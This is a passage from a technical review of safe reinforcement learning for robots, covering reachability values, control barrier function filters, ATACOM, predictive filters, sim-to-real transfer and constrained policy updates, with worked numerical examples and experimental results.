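where $R$ and $C$ are the expected future reward and cost, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. When a violation is unlikely, the policy pursues reward and pays a penalty for cost. When a violation is almost certain, it ignores the reward and tries only to keep the damage low.

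RESPO measures damage as a sum of costs because the worst margin gives too little guidance once a violation is unavoidable. If the robot is bound to hit the pillar hard, backing away promptly doesn't improve the worst margin, but it reduces the total cost. Ganai and colleagues show that, in a deterministic setting with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy under their objective returns to the recoverable set whenever it can.

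The probability $p$ has to describe what the safest policy could achieve, but the policy being trained is usually not that safe yet. RESPO therefore updates $p$ more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Ganai and colleagues prove that, with this ordering, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions. When they updated $p$ much faster or slower, the policies became overcautious and earned less reward.

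RESPO was tested in simulation against seven other safe learning methods. In a task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, an earlier method that penalised the worst violation earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. In a running task, RESPO earned the most reward of all the safe methods and had no violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero also had few violations, but in several tasks it earned almost no reward. When two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel, RESPO kept both clear of the walls, but drones hit the walls with each of the three other methods tested on that task.

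Training on a physical robot remains a problem because RESPO learns $p$ from violations. Ganai and colleagues leave limiting those violations during training to later work.

### A better model opens up more room

Yang and colleagues address that problem. To avoid every violation, a robot has to stay in states from which it knows it can recover, and which states those are depends on its model of its own movement. Suppose the wheeled robot knows where the pillar is but knows only that its brakes can slow it at a rate between 1 and 2 m/s². It has to plan for 1 m/s², so with 1.5 m of room it can drive no faster than 1.7 m/s. A few test stops at lower speeds show that the brakes provide at least 1.8 m/s². The robot can now safely drive at 2.3 m/s and collect data at speeds that it previously had to avoid.

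The dependence is circular: a better model enlarges the zone in which the robot may collect data, and those data improve the model. The method, safe equilibrium exploration, works through this circle one half at a time. Its model lists every next state that each action might lead to. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest *feasible zone*, meaning the set of state-action pairs from which the robot can stay safe for ever, even if the worst outcome on the list always happens.
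2. Try every action in that zone, record what happens, and cross out the outcomes that the data rule out.

The second step also has to rule out outcomes beyond the zone, or the zone could never grow. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires a continuity assumption. They use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the outcome can change when the state and action change by a given amount. For example, if the robot stops within 25 cm when braking from 1 m/s, the bound limits how much farther it could travel when braking from 1.1 m/s.

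The model's uncertainty provably never grows, and the zone never shrinks. With finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the best that can be learned from data collected in the zone. The zone can still leave out truly recoverable states, because the robot has no safe way to find out about them.

The algorithm expanded the zone without any violations in three small simulated tasks. It found all of the true feasible zone in 8 rounds for a point mass that could speed up or slow down, 96% in 10 rounds for a vehicle steering around a rectangular obstacle, and only 52% in 14 rounds for a pendulum.

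The results were very sensitive to the Lipschitz bound the algorithm was given at the start. In the point-mass task the true bound was 1.73. With a bound of 1.90 the algorithm still found the whole zone, but with 2.00, an excess of 16%, it stopped after two rounds, having found about 1% of the zone. A bound below the true one would be worse, because the algorithm could then rule out outcomes that really happen, so an engineer has to choose a number that is certainly high enough.

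The method's assumptions are also hard to meet on a physical robot. The point-mass task had 6,355 combinations of state and action, and the algorithm assumes that the robot can try every one in its zone, starting from any state, with the same result each time. The algorithm must also be given the forbidden states in advance, so it can learn how the wheeled robot brakes but not where the pillar is. A later section, "How can a robot enlarge the region it knows to be safe?", covers methods that enlarge a region of safe policies instead.

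### From test drives to a real car

Jiang and colleagues applied the reachability value to a production car that has to swerve around an obstacle. Their margin measures whichever danger is worse, hitting the obstacle or losing control of the car. Five professional drivers drove more than 300 avoidance runs on a test site. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples, and about 35% of the trajectories were collisions. The team learned the discounted value from these samples with $\gamma = 0.99$.

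They then turned the value into a cost that is zero when $V(s) \ge 0$ and rises to 1 as $V$ falls further below zero. This avoids the problem with costs that penalise every approach to an obstacle. The wheeled robot could pass 30 cm from the pillar without penalty if it was going slowly enough.

The team trained the policy in simulation, using a PID Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty, and compared it with two variants over ten random seeds. None of the three hit the obstacle, so the comparison is of how often the car got past it and reached the target without leaving the road or turning too far. The car did so in 100% of runs with the reachability cost and the PID method, 90% with the reachability cost and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and 70% with a cost based only on the present margin.

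Finally, the team ran the finished policy on the real car at about 15 m/s, on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3 and with electronic stability control off. Compared with a conventional planner and controller, the policy reduced the car's peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and its peak turning rate from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. The two systems differed in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the reachability cost alone. The policy had also stopped learning by then, and the dangerous data came from professional drivers, a source that few robots have an equivalent of.

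### Exact on a grid, approximate in a network

The classical way to compute $V$ is to divide the state space into cells and update the value in each cell until the values stop changing. With 100 values per dimension, the straight-line example needs 10,000 cells because it has two dimensions, distance and speed. A robot on a floor, with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, needs 100 million. Feng and colleagues describe their humanoid with 69 numbers, which would take $10^{138}$ cells. Safe equilibrium exploration also scales badly, since the worst-case time for its second step grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Ten times as many pairs could take a thousand times as long.

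Neural networks remove the need for a grid, but the proofs no longer apply to the result. Rao and colleagues built a method that learns reward and safety together, and they prove that for finite problems the converged policy stays safe at all times. When they replaced the tables with neural networks, their simulated robots came close to zero violations but didn't always reach it. Wang and Zhang's proof for learned sets holds only if the classifier's error is bounded in every relevant state, which a test on sampled states can't establish.

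Errors matter most near $V(s) = 0$, where a small one makes an unrecoverable state appear safe. The network may also assign any value to states unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues treat such states as unrecoverable, and they reduce their number by training a second policy to seek them out. This raised the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognised after unfamiliar pushes from 67% to 89%. The search took place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting values as uncalibrated, so a predicted failure rate of 10% may not correspond to one fall in ten. A safety filter that uses a learned value to approve or change actions is subject to all of these errors.

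## Can unsafe actions be corrected before the robot carries them out?

A safety filter can use the reachability value $V$ from the previous section to replace any action that would take $V$ below zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists two other common designs. One slows the robot as it approaches the edge of a known safe region, and the other predicts where an action would lead and checks that the robot could still avoid failure from there.

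### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Suppose the wheeled robot now has a map that shows the pillar, and it can set its velocity directly, so it can stop at once. If $p$ is its position, a convenient margin function is

$$h(p) = |p|^2 - 0.25$$

This is zero on the pillar's surface, like the distance used so far, but it has a simpler gradient, $\nabla h = 2p$, which points straight away from the pillar. When the robot moves with velocity $v$, the margin changes at the rate $\nabla h \cdot v$. A *control barrier function* filter limits how fast the margin can fall:

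$$\nabla h(p) \cdot v \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(p)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the pillar, $h$ is large, so the margin can fall quickly. At the surface, $h$ is zero, so the margin can't fall.

If the proposed velocity breaks the limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that respects it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, calculate this with a single formula:

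$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{|\nabla h|^2}\,\nabla h$$

Suppose the robot is at (−1, 0), $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy proposes (1, 0), which is 1 m/s straight at the pillar.

1. The margin is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so it may fall by at most 0.75 per second.
2. The gradient is (−2, 0), so the proposed velocity would make the margin fall by 2 per second.
3. The filter adds 1.25 × (−2, 0) / 4 = (−0.625, 0), and the robot drives at (0.375, 0).

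If the policy keeps proposing (1, 0), the margin shrinks as $0.75\,e^{-t}$. The robot is 3.6 cm from the pillar's surface after three seconds and 5 mm after five, but it never touches the pillar. A sideways velocity of (0, 1) at the starting point would have passed unchanged, because it doesn't reduce the margin.

A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later. With $\alpha = 5$, the robot keeps its full speed until it is 24 cm from the surface, which leaves less room for errors in the map or the brakes.

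The formula assumes that the robot adjusts its velocity continuously, but a computer adjusts it in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of 0.01 s or less short enough in practice. The error is harmless for the round pillar, because a straight step leaves slightly more margin than the filter predicts, but on the inside of a curved wall it leaves slightly less.

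### Safe but stuck

The creeping robot is in a *deadlock*. It is safe, but the filter cancels every move towards the goal. On the line through the pillar's centre, the policy's whole velocity points into the pillar, so the correction removes all of it.

A small disturbance is enough to free the robot. If the robot is at the surface but 1 mm off the centre line, the filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into the pillar. The remaining velocity carries the robot along the surface and further from the line, where the filter removes less. The robot reaches the side of the pillar in about 3.5 seconds and can then drive on. The random noise in a learning policy would normally move the robot the first millimetre off the line.

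Noise doesn't help with a U-shaped obstacle whose open side faces the robot. The robot drives in and stops at the back wall, with the goal on the other side. If noise moves it to the left, the goal is now slightly to its right, so the robot slides back to the middle. To escape, it has to reverse out of the U, away from the goal. The filter won't make it reverse, because it always returns the safe action closest to the policy's original action.

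Jun and Joa's simulated car got stuck in a similar way when its filter followed only the preferred parking manoeuvre. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) also found that a hand-written policy got stuck at complex obstacles, even though a safety layer prevented collisions. A learning policy has a better chance of escaping because the reward at the goal can teach it to reverse, but finding the way out of a deep U-shaped obstacle by exploring may still take a long time.

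### Robots that can't stop at once

Most robots control their acceleration, not their velocity. The filter then has to consider how fast the margin is already falling. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a condition of this form for joint positions and for distances between parts of the robot:

$$\ddot h + \kappa\,\dot h + \frac{\kappa^2}{4}\,h \ \ge\ 0$$

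Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, $\ddot h$ is the rate at which $\dot h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a constant the engineer chooses.

The robot from the previous section drives at the pillar at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². If $h$ is the distance to the surface, $v$ is the speed and $\kappa = 2$, the condition limits the forward acceleration to at most $h - 2v$. At 2 m from the pillar this limit is −2 m/s², so the robot has to brake as hard as it can. At 1 m it is −3 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, although the robot could still just stop in time. The filter therefore keeps the robot well inside its recoverable set. If the robot gets too close anyway, perhaps after a push, no action satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

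Muraccioli and colleagues built a filter called Acc-CBF-QP that applies such conditions to all of a robot's joints at once, along with limits on speed and torque. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find accelerations that meet every limit while changing the policy's commands as little as possible. One version minimises the change to the policy's torques, and the other minimises the change to the accelerations those torques would cause. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, each step took about 0.35 milliseconds.

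The team ran a walking policy on the physical H1 with and without the filter. The policy had already learned in simulation to respect several of the limits. The table shows violations per second, added up over all joints:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
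| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version reduced the total by 92%, but almost all of the reduction came from torque limits. Joint speeds improved only a little, and the acceleration version made them worse. There were no self-collisions to prevent.

Both versions eliminated every violation in simulation, so the violations that remained on the real robot probably come from errors in the robot's model. The mass in the official H1 model was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the team could correct it only approximately. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that if such errors change a joint's acceleration by at most $\varepsilon$, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most $\varepsilon/\kappa$.

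On a Kinova Gen3 arm, which is bolted down and easier to model, the filter eliminated violations on the hardware too. The team used a publicly available reaching policy, trained without safety limits, and started it from an unfamiliar pose. Without the filter, one joint went past its limit and the arm shut down. In normal use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path.

None of these limits forbids falling. In a simulated stress test, the H1 policy received aggressive speed commands in 200 trials. With torque limits but no filter, it typically violated a joint or collision limit after about 2.6 seconds. The filter prevented those violations, but the robot fell after about 3 seconds in every trial. On uneven ground, the limits sometimes conflicted and left the filter with no solution, so it had to switch to a simpler controller.

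These tests show that a barrier filter can run on a humanoid in real time. Neither robot was learning, so the tests didn't cover a filter correcting a policy that keeps changing.

### Building the constraint into the actions

ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, changes what the policy's actions mean, so that it can't choose an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues start by adding a *slack variable* $\mu$ and requiring

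$$h(s) - \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

This is the original constraint in another form, since the slack is the margin. For the wheeled robot, we can picture $h$ as the height of a landscape at each point of the floor. The robot is safe as long as it stays where $h$ is at least zero.

The slack $\mu$ changes at the rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is a virtual control and $\alpha(\mu)$ shrinks to zero as $\mu$ does. The slack can therefore approach zero but never reach it in finite time.

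At each step, the algorithm computes which combinations of real and virtual motion are tangent to the landscape, and the policy sets how far to move in each direction. One further term cancels any drift that would carry the robot off the landscape, and another pulls it back after small errors.

With the same $h$ as before and $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$, the tangent directions at (−1, 0) have to satisfy

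$$-2\,v_x = 0.75\,u_\mu$$

One solution of length 1 is pure sideways motion, with $v_y = 1$. The other is $v_x = 0.35$ with $u_\mu = -0.94$, so if the policy chooses one unit of forward motion, the robot drives forward at 0.35 m/s. The same choice gives 0.68 m/s at the starting point (−2, 0), 0.09 m/s at 10 cm from the pillar and 0 m/s at the surface. Sideways motion keeps its full speed everywhere.

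ATACOM needs no fallback policy and no optimisation at each step, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. But its safety proof requires a differentiable constraint and a known model of how the robot moves. The robot must also have at least as many independent controls as constraints that are at their limit at the same time. A robot that can move in two directions could handle a corner between two walls, but not a point where three constraints meet. If outside disturbances are bounded, the constraint violations are also bounded.

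The term that pulls the robot back relies on the gradient, which can vanish. At the centre of the pillar, $\nabla h = (0, 0)$, so the term would give a robot there no direction to leave in. Liu and colleagues exclude the area around such points from the guarantee.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* used ATACOM on a TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. The constraints came from neural networks that had learned the distance to complicated shapes, which gave the method a gradient even for irregular obstacles. The physical robot had no collisions in trials where it reached into a shelf or interacted with a person, but its policies had already finished training in simulation.

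Liu and colleagues later used ATACOM while a physical robot was still learning. The robot, an arm playing the fast game of air hockey, started with a policy from earlier training and safely fine-tuned it on the real table. This is much closer to safe exploration than the tests of finished policies, although the engineers had to supply the constraints and a model of the arm.

ATACOM also slows the robot when it retreats. At 10 cm from the pillar, one unit of action moves the robot at 0.09 m/s, whether it drives forward or backs away. In 2026, Magliano and colleagues introduced a directional version that first checks whether the action would reduce the margin. If it wouldn't, the algorithm ignores that constraint for the step, and the robot can retreat at full speed.

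In simulation, with 15 training runs per method, the directional version learned faster than the other version in every task. The tasks were playing air hockey with two different robot arms and flying a drone that followed a moving target around a large cylinder. The directional version generally violated constraints less often or about as often as the other, except early in training, when it allowed more movement. Fast shots in air hockey also caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

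### When nobody can write the constraint down

So far, an engineer has supplied $h$. Suppose the wheeled robot must instead get $h$ from its bumper, with $h = 0$ when there is no contact and $h = -1$ when there is. Away from the pillar, both $h$ and its gradient are zero. The barrier condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so the filter allows every velocity, including full speed toward the pillar from a millimetre away. On contact, the condition becomes $0 \ge \alpha$, which no velocity can satisfy, and the formula for the correction divides by zero.

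A barrier filter and ATACOM both need a margin that changes gradually, so that its gradient shows which way is safer. If no sensor or map provides one, the robot has to learn it. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends ATACOM to learn the constraint from cost data. The extended method, D-ATACOM, still needs a model of the robot's motion.

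The learned quantity is the expected total of future violations, with later ones discounted:

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \max\big(-h(s_t),\,0\big)\Big]$$

With the bumper, $F$ is the discounted number of steps the robot will spend in contact. A neural network that learns $F$ from collisions can predict that it rises gradually as the robot approaches the pillar, which gives ATACOM a usable gradient. Because $F$ covers future steps, it can also account for the robot's speed.

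Two states with the same expected cost can carry different risks, so the network predicts a bell-shaped distribution with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. D-ATACOM limits the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. For the worst 10%, the constraint is

$$m + 1.75\,\sigma \ \le\ \delta$$

If the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the left side is 0.45. For a state with the same mean and no uncertainty, it would be only 0.1.

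The threshold $\delta$ can't be zero because the network's output is always slightly positive. D-ATACOM lowers the threshold when the measured cost is over budget and raises it when the cost is under budget. It also keeps unsafe experiences in a separate store, so they don't disappear from the training data as the robot becomes safer.

In experiments, D-ATACOM was safer during training than the methods Günster and colleagues compared it with, and its final performance was similar or better. It learned faster when safety and reward conflicted, but its more cautious exploration slowed learning when the best policy was safe anyway.

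But the method can't prevent the first collisions, because $F$ has nothing to learn from until they happen. Magliano and colleagues found that some later collisions are avoidable. In one air hockey task, where the policy controlled the arm's velocity, they removed an initial phase of unconstrained exploration, fixed the threshold and learned the immediate constraint instead of $F$. The arm learned faster and violated the constraint less. This shortcut suits a robot that can stop at once, but a fast robot with weak brakes would still need to look ahead.

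### Planning a safe stop

A *predictive filter* accepts an action only if the robot could still reach safety afterwards. The simplest version simulates the proposed action, followed by a fallback policy such as full braking. If the simulated robot stops without violating a constraint, the filter accepts the action; otherwise, the real robot brakes.

Suppose the wheeled robot is 1.25 m from the pillar, moving at 2 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, and the policy proposes to keep going. The filter accepts because the robot would travel 0.2 m during the step and 1 m while braking, stopping 5 cm short of the pillar. At the next step, the robot is 1.05 m away. Continuing for another step and then braking would again take 1.2 m, so the filter rejects the proposal and the robot brakes, stopping 5 cm from the pillar. The barrier filter with $\kappa = 2$ would already have required full braking 2 m from the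 pillar.

This check needs only a yes-or-no answer for each simulated state, not a gradient. But the filter needs that answer before the robot reaches that state, and the bumper provides it only on contact.

If the filter tries only one fallback, it can reject actions that are safe. A robot that is too close to stop might still be able to swerve. A more flexible filter searches for its own sequence of $N$ actions:

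$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} |a_0 - a_{\text{proposed}}|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } t, \quad s_N \text{ at rest}$$

The model of the robot's motion links each state in the plan to the next. Only the first action has to resemble the policy's proposal, since the rest of the plan is there to show that the robot can stop safely.

An obstacle makes this search nonconvex, because averaging two safe plans that pass the pillar on opposite sides can produce a plan that runs through it. As in trajectory optimisation, the solver can get stuck on one side or fail to find a plan when one exists. If it fails, the robot can carry out the rest of the last successful plan, which ends in a stop. This keeps the robot safe as long as the model is accurate, but it can leave the robot stopped in front of an obstacle it could have driven around.

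### Does filtering spoil the learning?

A policy that trains behind a filter never experiences the consequences of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulated navigation task with randomly placed obstacles. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, with both and with neither. The table shows how often the finished policies reached the goal in 1,000 new layouts:

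| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty (CBF-RL) | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had any protection, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem. The penalty grows with the amount by which a proposed velocity breaks the barrier condition and with the size of the filter's correction. For the example at (−1, 0), it would be about 2 before the team's weighting.

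The penalty seems to matter much more than the filter for the finished policy, because adding the filter during training raised the policy's success rate when run without it by less than one percentage point. The gap widened when the team added random disturbances to the motion, with success rates of 91.7% for both and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

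Yang and colleagues then used CBF-RL to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, with all exploration in simulation, and ran the finished policy on the physical robot without a filter. When an operator's commands would have steered the robot into an obstacle, it changed its velocity to avoid the collision. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms failed to do.

S-3PO, the method by Sun and colleagues that assigns an imaginary cost to blocked actions, measures danger differently. It simulates both the proposed action and the corrected one, then sets the cost to the difference in safety between the two results. Suppose the robot is 20 cm from the pillar and proposes a step of 30 cm, which the filter shortens to 20 cm. If only distance mattered, the imaginary cost would be 0.1, for the 10 cm the robot would have driven into the pillar. The actual measure also accounts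 for speed. In one test, this cost produced safer policies than one based on how much the filter changed the action.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy's imaginary cost is zero throughout a run, the same run without the filter has no violations. In simulated tasks with wheeled, swimming and four-legged robots, S-3PO had no violations during filtered training. After each round, the team tested the policy without the filter for 10,000 steps, and its cost fell to nearly zero. On a physical robot, these tests would be risky early in training.

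The zero-violation guarantee assumes a perfect simulator of the robot's motion and very short time steps. It also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any moment, which rules out narrow gaps and the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. The barrier filter in CBF-RL's navigation task has a similar weakness, because it corrects only for the nearest obstacle.

Both methods try to produce a policy that is safe without the filter. If the filter stays on after training, the case against filtering is much weaker. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot can then learn as good a policy as if it had searched only among safe policies from the start. Their theorem has four main conditions:

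- The filter is perfect. It blocks an action if, and only if, that action could take the robot out of its recoverable set.
- Every training episode starts inside the recoverable set.
- The robot's dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The robot uses the same filter after training.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, so the robot can carry out exactly the safe actions in each state. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result of any safe policy. A learning algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in this one, provided it still explores enough.

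The filters described above don't meet the first condition. At (−1, 0), the wheeled robot could safely have driven at 1 m/s, since it can stop at once, but the barrier filter limited it to 0.375 m/s. If the robot loses reward every second, the lower speed reduces the best achievable score. A predictive filter that checks only braking also blocks safe swerves. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, so a robot in a deep U could still spend most of its training at the back wall.

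Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and earned reward for circling quickly inside a square wall in the other. One filter used a learned reachability value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop.

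With the predictive filter, the car had no violations in either task over five training runs. The learned value was sometimes wrong, but the car still had fewer violations than with either of two unfiltered methods. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the predictive filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

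The violation counts exclude the filters' own training, which presumably included many crashes. The reachability value and the fallback policy were first trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, whereas the comparisons covered 100,000 steps in the first task and 150,000 in the second. The predictive filter also needed a simulator to look ahead at every step, and its predictions would be less accurate on a physical robot.

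## Where does the first safe policy come from?

A safety filter needs a map, a model of the robot's motion or a fallback policy before the robot takes its first step. The robot can't get these by exploring, because exploring isn't safe without them.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest possible cases. A robot moves along a line, and its expected next position is

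$$a x + b u$$

where $x$ is its present position, $u$ is the command, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that it doesn't know. Suppose the robot is at $x = 1$ and has to stay between −2 and 2. Doing nothing is unsafe if $a = 3$. The command $u = -1$ is safe if $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, but if $b = -1$ it takes the robot to 4. Whatever command the robot chooses, some pair of constants makes it unsafe. (At exactly $x = 0$ the robot can safely do nothing, but that teaches it nothing about $a$ or $b$, and the first disturbance moves it away.)

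Schiffer and Janson assume that the robot knows a range for each constant and has one controller that keeps it within the limits. They note that the second assumption is close to assuming that the robot can identify at least one safe controller. With these assumptions, if the random disturbances are large enough, the robot can stay safe with high probability and still learn at the same rate as a robot without limits.

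*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general and bleaker result about a learner that can't rule out any computable environment and explores enough to become optimal eventually in all of them. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. If no course of action earns nearly perfect reward forever, then any event, including the learner's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of reach.

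The theorem concerns infinite time, and a robot doesn't need to be optimal in every computable world. Even knowing that the brakes slow the robot down rules out most of those worlds. Cohen and colleagues also suggest having a mentor explore on the learner's behalf. In the long run, their agent performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help.

Prior knowledge is arguably the most effective way to make exploration safe, according to the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but it is often task-specific and not always available. For robots, it usually comes from a simulator, recorded data, a demonstration or a hand-written controller.

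### Practising in a simulator

A simulator allows any number of harmless failures, but its physics never quite match the real robot's. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. The engineer trains one policy on thousands of simulated robots that differ in mass, friction, motor strength and delay, hoping that the real robot will resemble some of them. If the policy then works on the real robot without further training, this is called zero-shot transfer.

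Zero-shot transfer is now common for walking robots. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe how quickly this changed. In 2018, Tan and colleagues found that randomisation alone wasn't enough for a four-legged robot, and they had to improve the simulation of its motors first. By 2022, Rudin and colleagues could train a policy to walk on rough ground in about twenty minutes, and it worked on the real robot. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows ten of the company's humanoids walking with the same network, trained only in simulation. Figure acknowledges that the guarantee for such a policy covers only the simulated robots.

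Randomisation helps only with the properties the engineer varies, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Suppose the wheeled robot's simulated braking ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s². From 2 m/s, the robot needs at most 1.11 m to stop, so a policy that brakes 1.2 m from the pillar never hits it in simulation. On a dusty floor where the real robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m and hits the pillar.

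A wider range would fix that error, but not errors in the simulator's structure. *World Models* (2026) gives the example of a physics engine that treats all bodies in contact as rigid. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors when the robot accelerates hard. They also warn that a policy that exploits errors in the simulator, as the Open Ant's foot-jittering did, can be dangerous on a real robot.

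Averaging collisions across simulations can hide a danger even when one of the simulations matches real conditions. Suppose a policy trains on ten simulated floors with a budget of 0.05 collisions per episode. If it averages 0.4 collisions per episode on the slipperiest floor and none on the others, the overall average is 0.04, which is within budget. If the real floor is the slippery one, the robot collides eight times as often as the budget allows.

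As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, saw this kind of underestimate on hardware. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation met their cost budgets in simulation but greatly exceeded them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_i\big(s'_{i,j}\big)$$

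Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the next state that simulator $i$ predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulated robots all end up in nearly the same place after a slow turn, but in a fast turn those on slippery floors slide wide, so the policy learns to slow down.

With this penalty, both real robots stayed within budget without further training. The race car also did its task better, because the more cautious policy no longer overshot the target. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the transfer is safe if $\lambda$ is large enough and the gap between simulation and reality is bounded. But the penalty depends on disagreement between the simulators, so it doesn't account for anything they all leave out, such as a weak battery.

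### Filtering the updates

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents RSGF-RL, a method designed to keep every policy produced during training within its constraint. It works like a safety filter, but acts on policy updates instead of the robot's actions.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $G(\theta)$ its expected cost minus the budget, so that the policy is acceptable when $G(\theta) \le 0$. Ordinary training proposes a change to $\theta$ that should increase the reward. RSGF-RL replaces it with the nearest change $\xi$ that satisfies

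$$\alpha\, G(\theta) + \nabla G(\theta) \cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\,|\xi|^2 \ \le\ 0$$

and then moves $\theta$ by a fraction of $\xi$. The middle term is the rate at which the change raises the cost. As with a control barrier function, the policy can approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly when it is close. The last term leaves room for the cost to rise faster than its present slope suggests.

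Suppose the policy has one parameter, the robot's speed, and each extra 1 m/s adds 1 to the expected cost. The budget is 0.5, the current expected cost is 0.2, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The change proposed in training is $\xi = 0.5$, but the largest change that satisfies the condition is 0.26. If each update applies half of the largest permitted change, the expected cost goes from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.41 and 0.45, and approaches 0.5 without exceeding it. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only once the cost exceeds the budget.

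This works perfectly only if the algorithm knows $G$ and its gradient. In practice it estimates them from $N$ episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that over $K$ updates, with probability at least $1 - K\delta$, the cost exceeds the budget by no more than a fixed amount, which shrinks as $N$ grows, down to a level set by any systematic error in the estimates. The proof assumes a first policy within budget and small enough steps, which can always be found. If the first policy is over budget, the excess decays as training continues, so RSGF-RL can correct an unsafe first policy over time but can't supply a safe one to start from.

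The required number of episodes grows with the number of parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters, sampled gradients of at most 1 per parameter, an error of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.001$, the formula requires about 400 million episodes per update. The experiments used between 2,048 and 8,192 simulated robots, each running for 24 to 32 steps per update. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't meet the theory's conditions.

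RSGF-RL also isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that it gets close to a critical point, where, to a first approximation, no small change improves the reward without breaking the constraint. Such a point would be the best policy in a convex problem, but in a nonconvex one it may beat only nearby policies, or not even those. The wheeled robot can therefore still get stuck on the longer side of the pillar.

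Learning also tended to stall when the cost was sparse and recorded only whether the whole episode was safe, so the team switched to a cost for each step that rises as the robot nears a limit. In theory, limiting this cost also limits the probability of a violation during an episode, but discounting loosens the bound. With the humanoid's settings (a target of 10%, a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps per episode), the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 300%, which provides no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100%.

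Results in simulation were much better than these guarantees. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO and eventually earned about as much reward. The walking constraint covered the robot's height, tilt and the balance of pressure under its feet. In a squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied between tasks.

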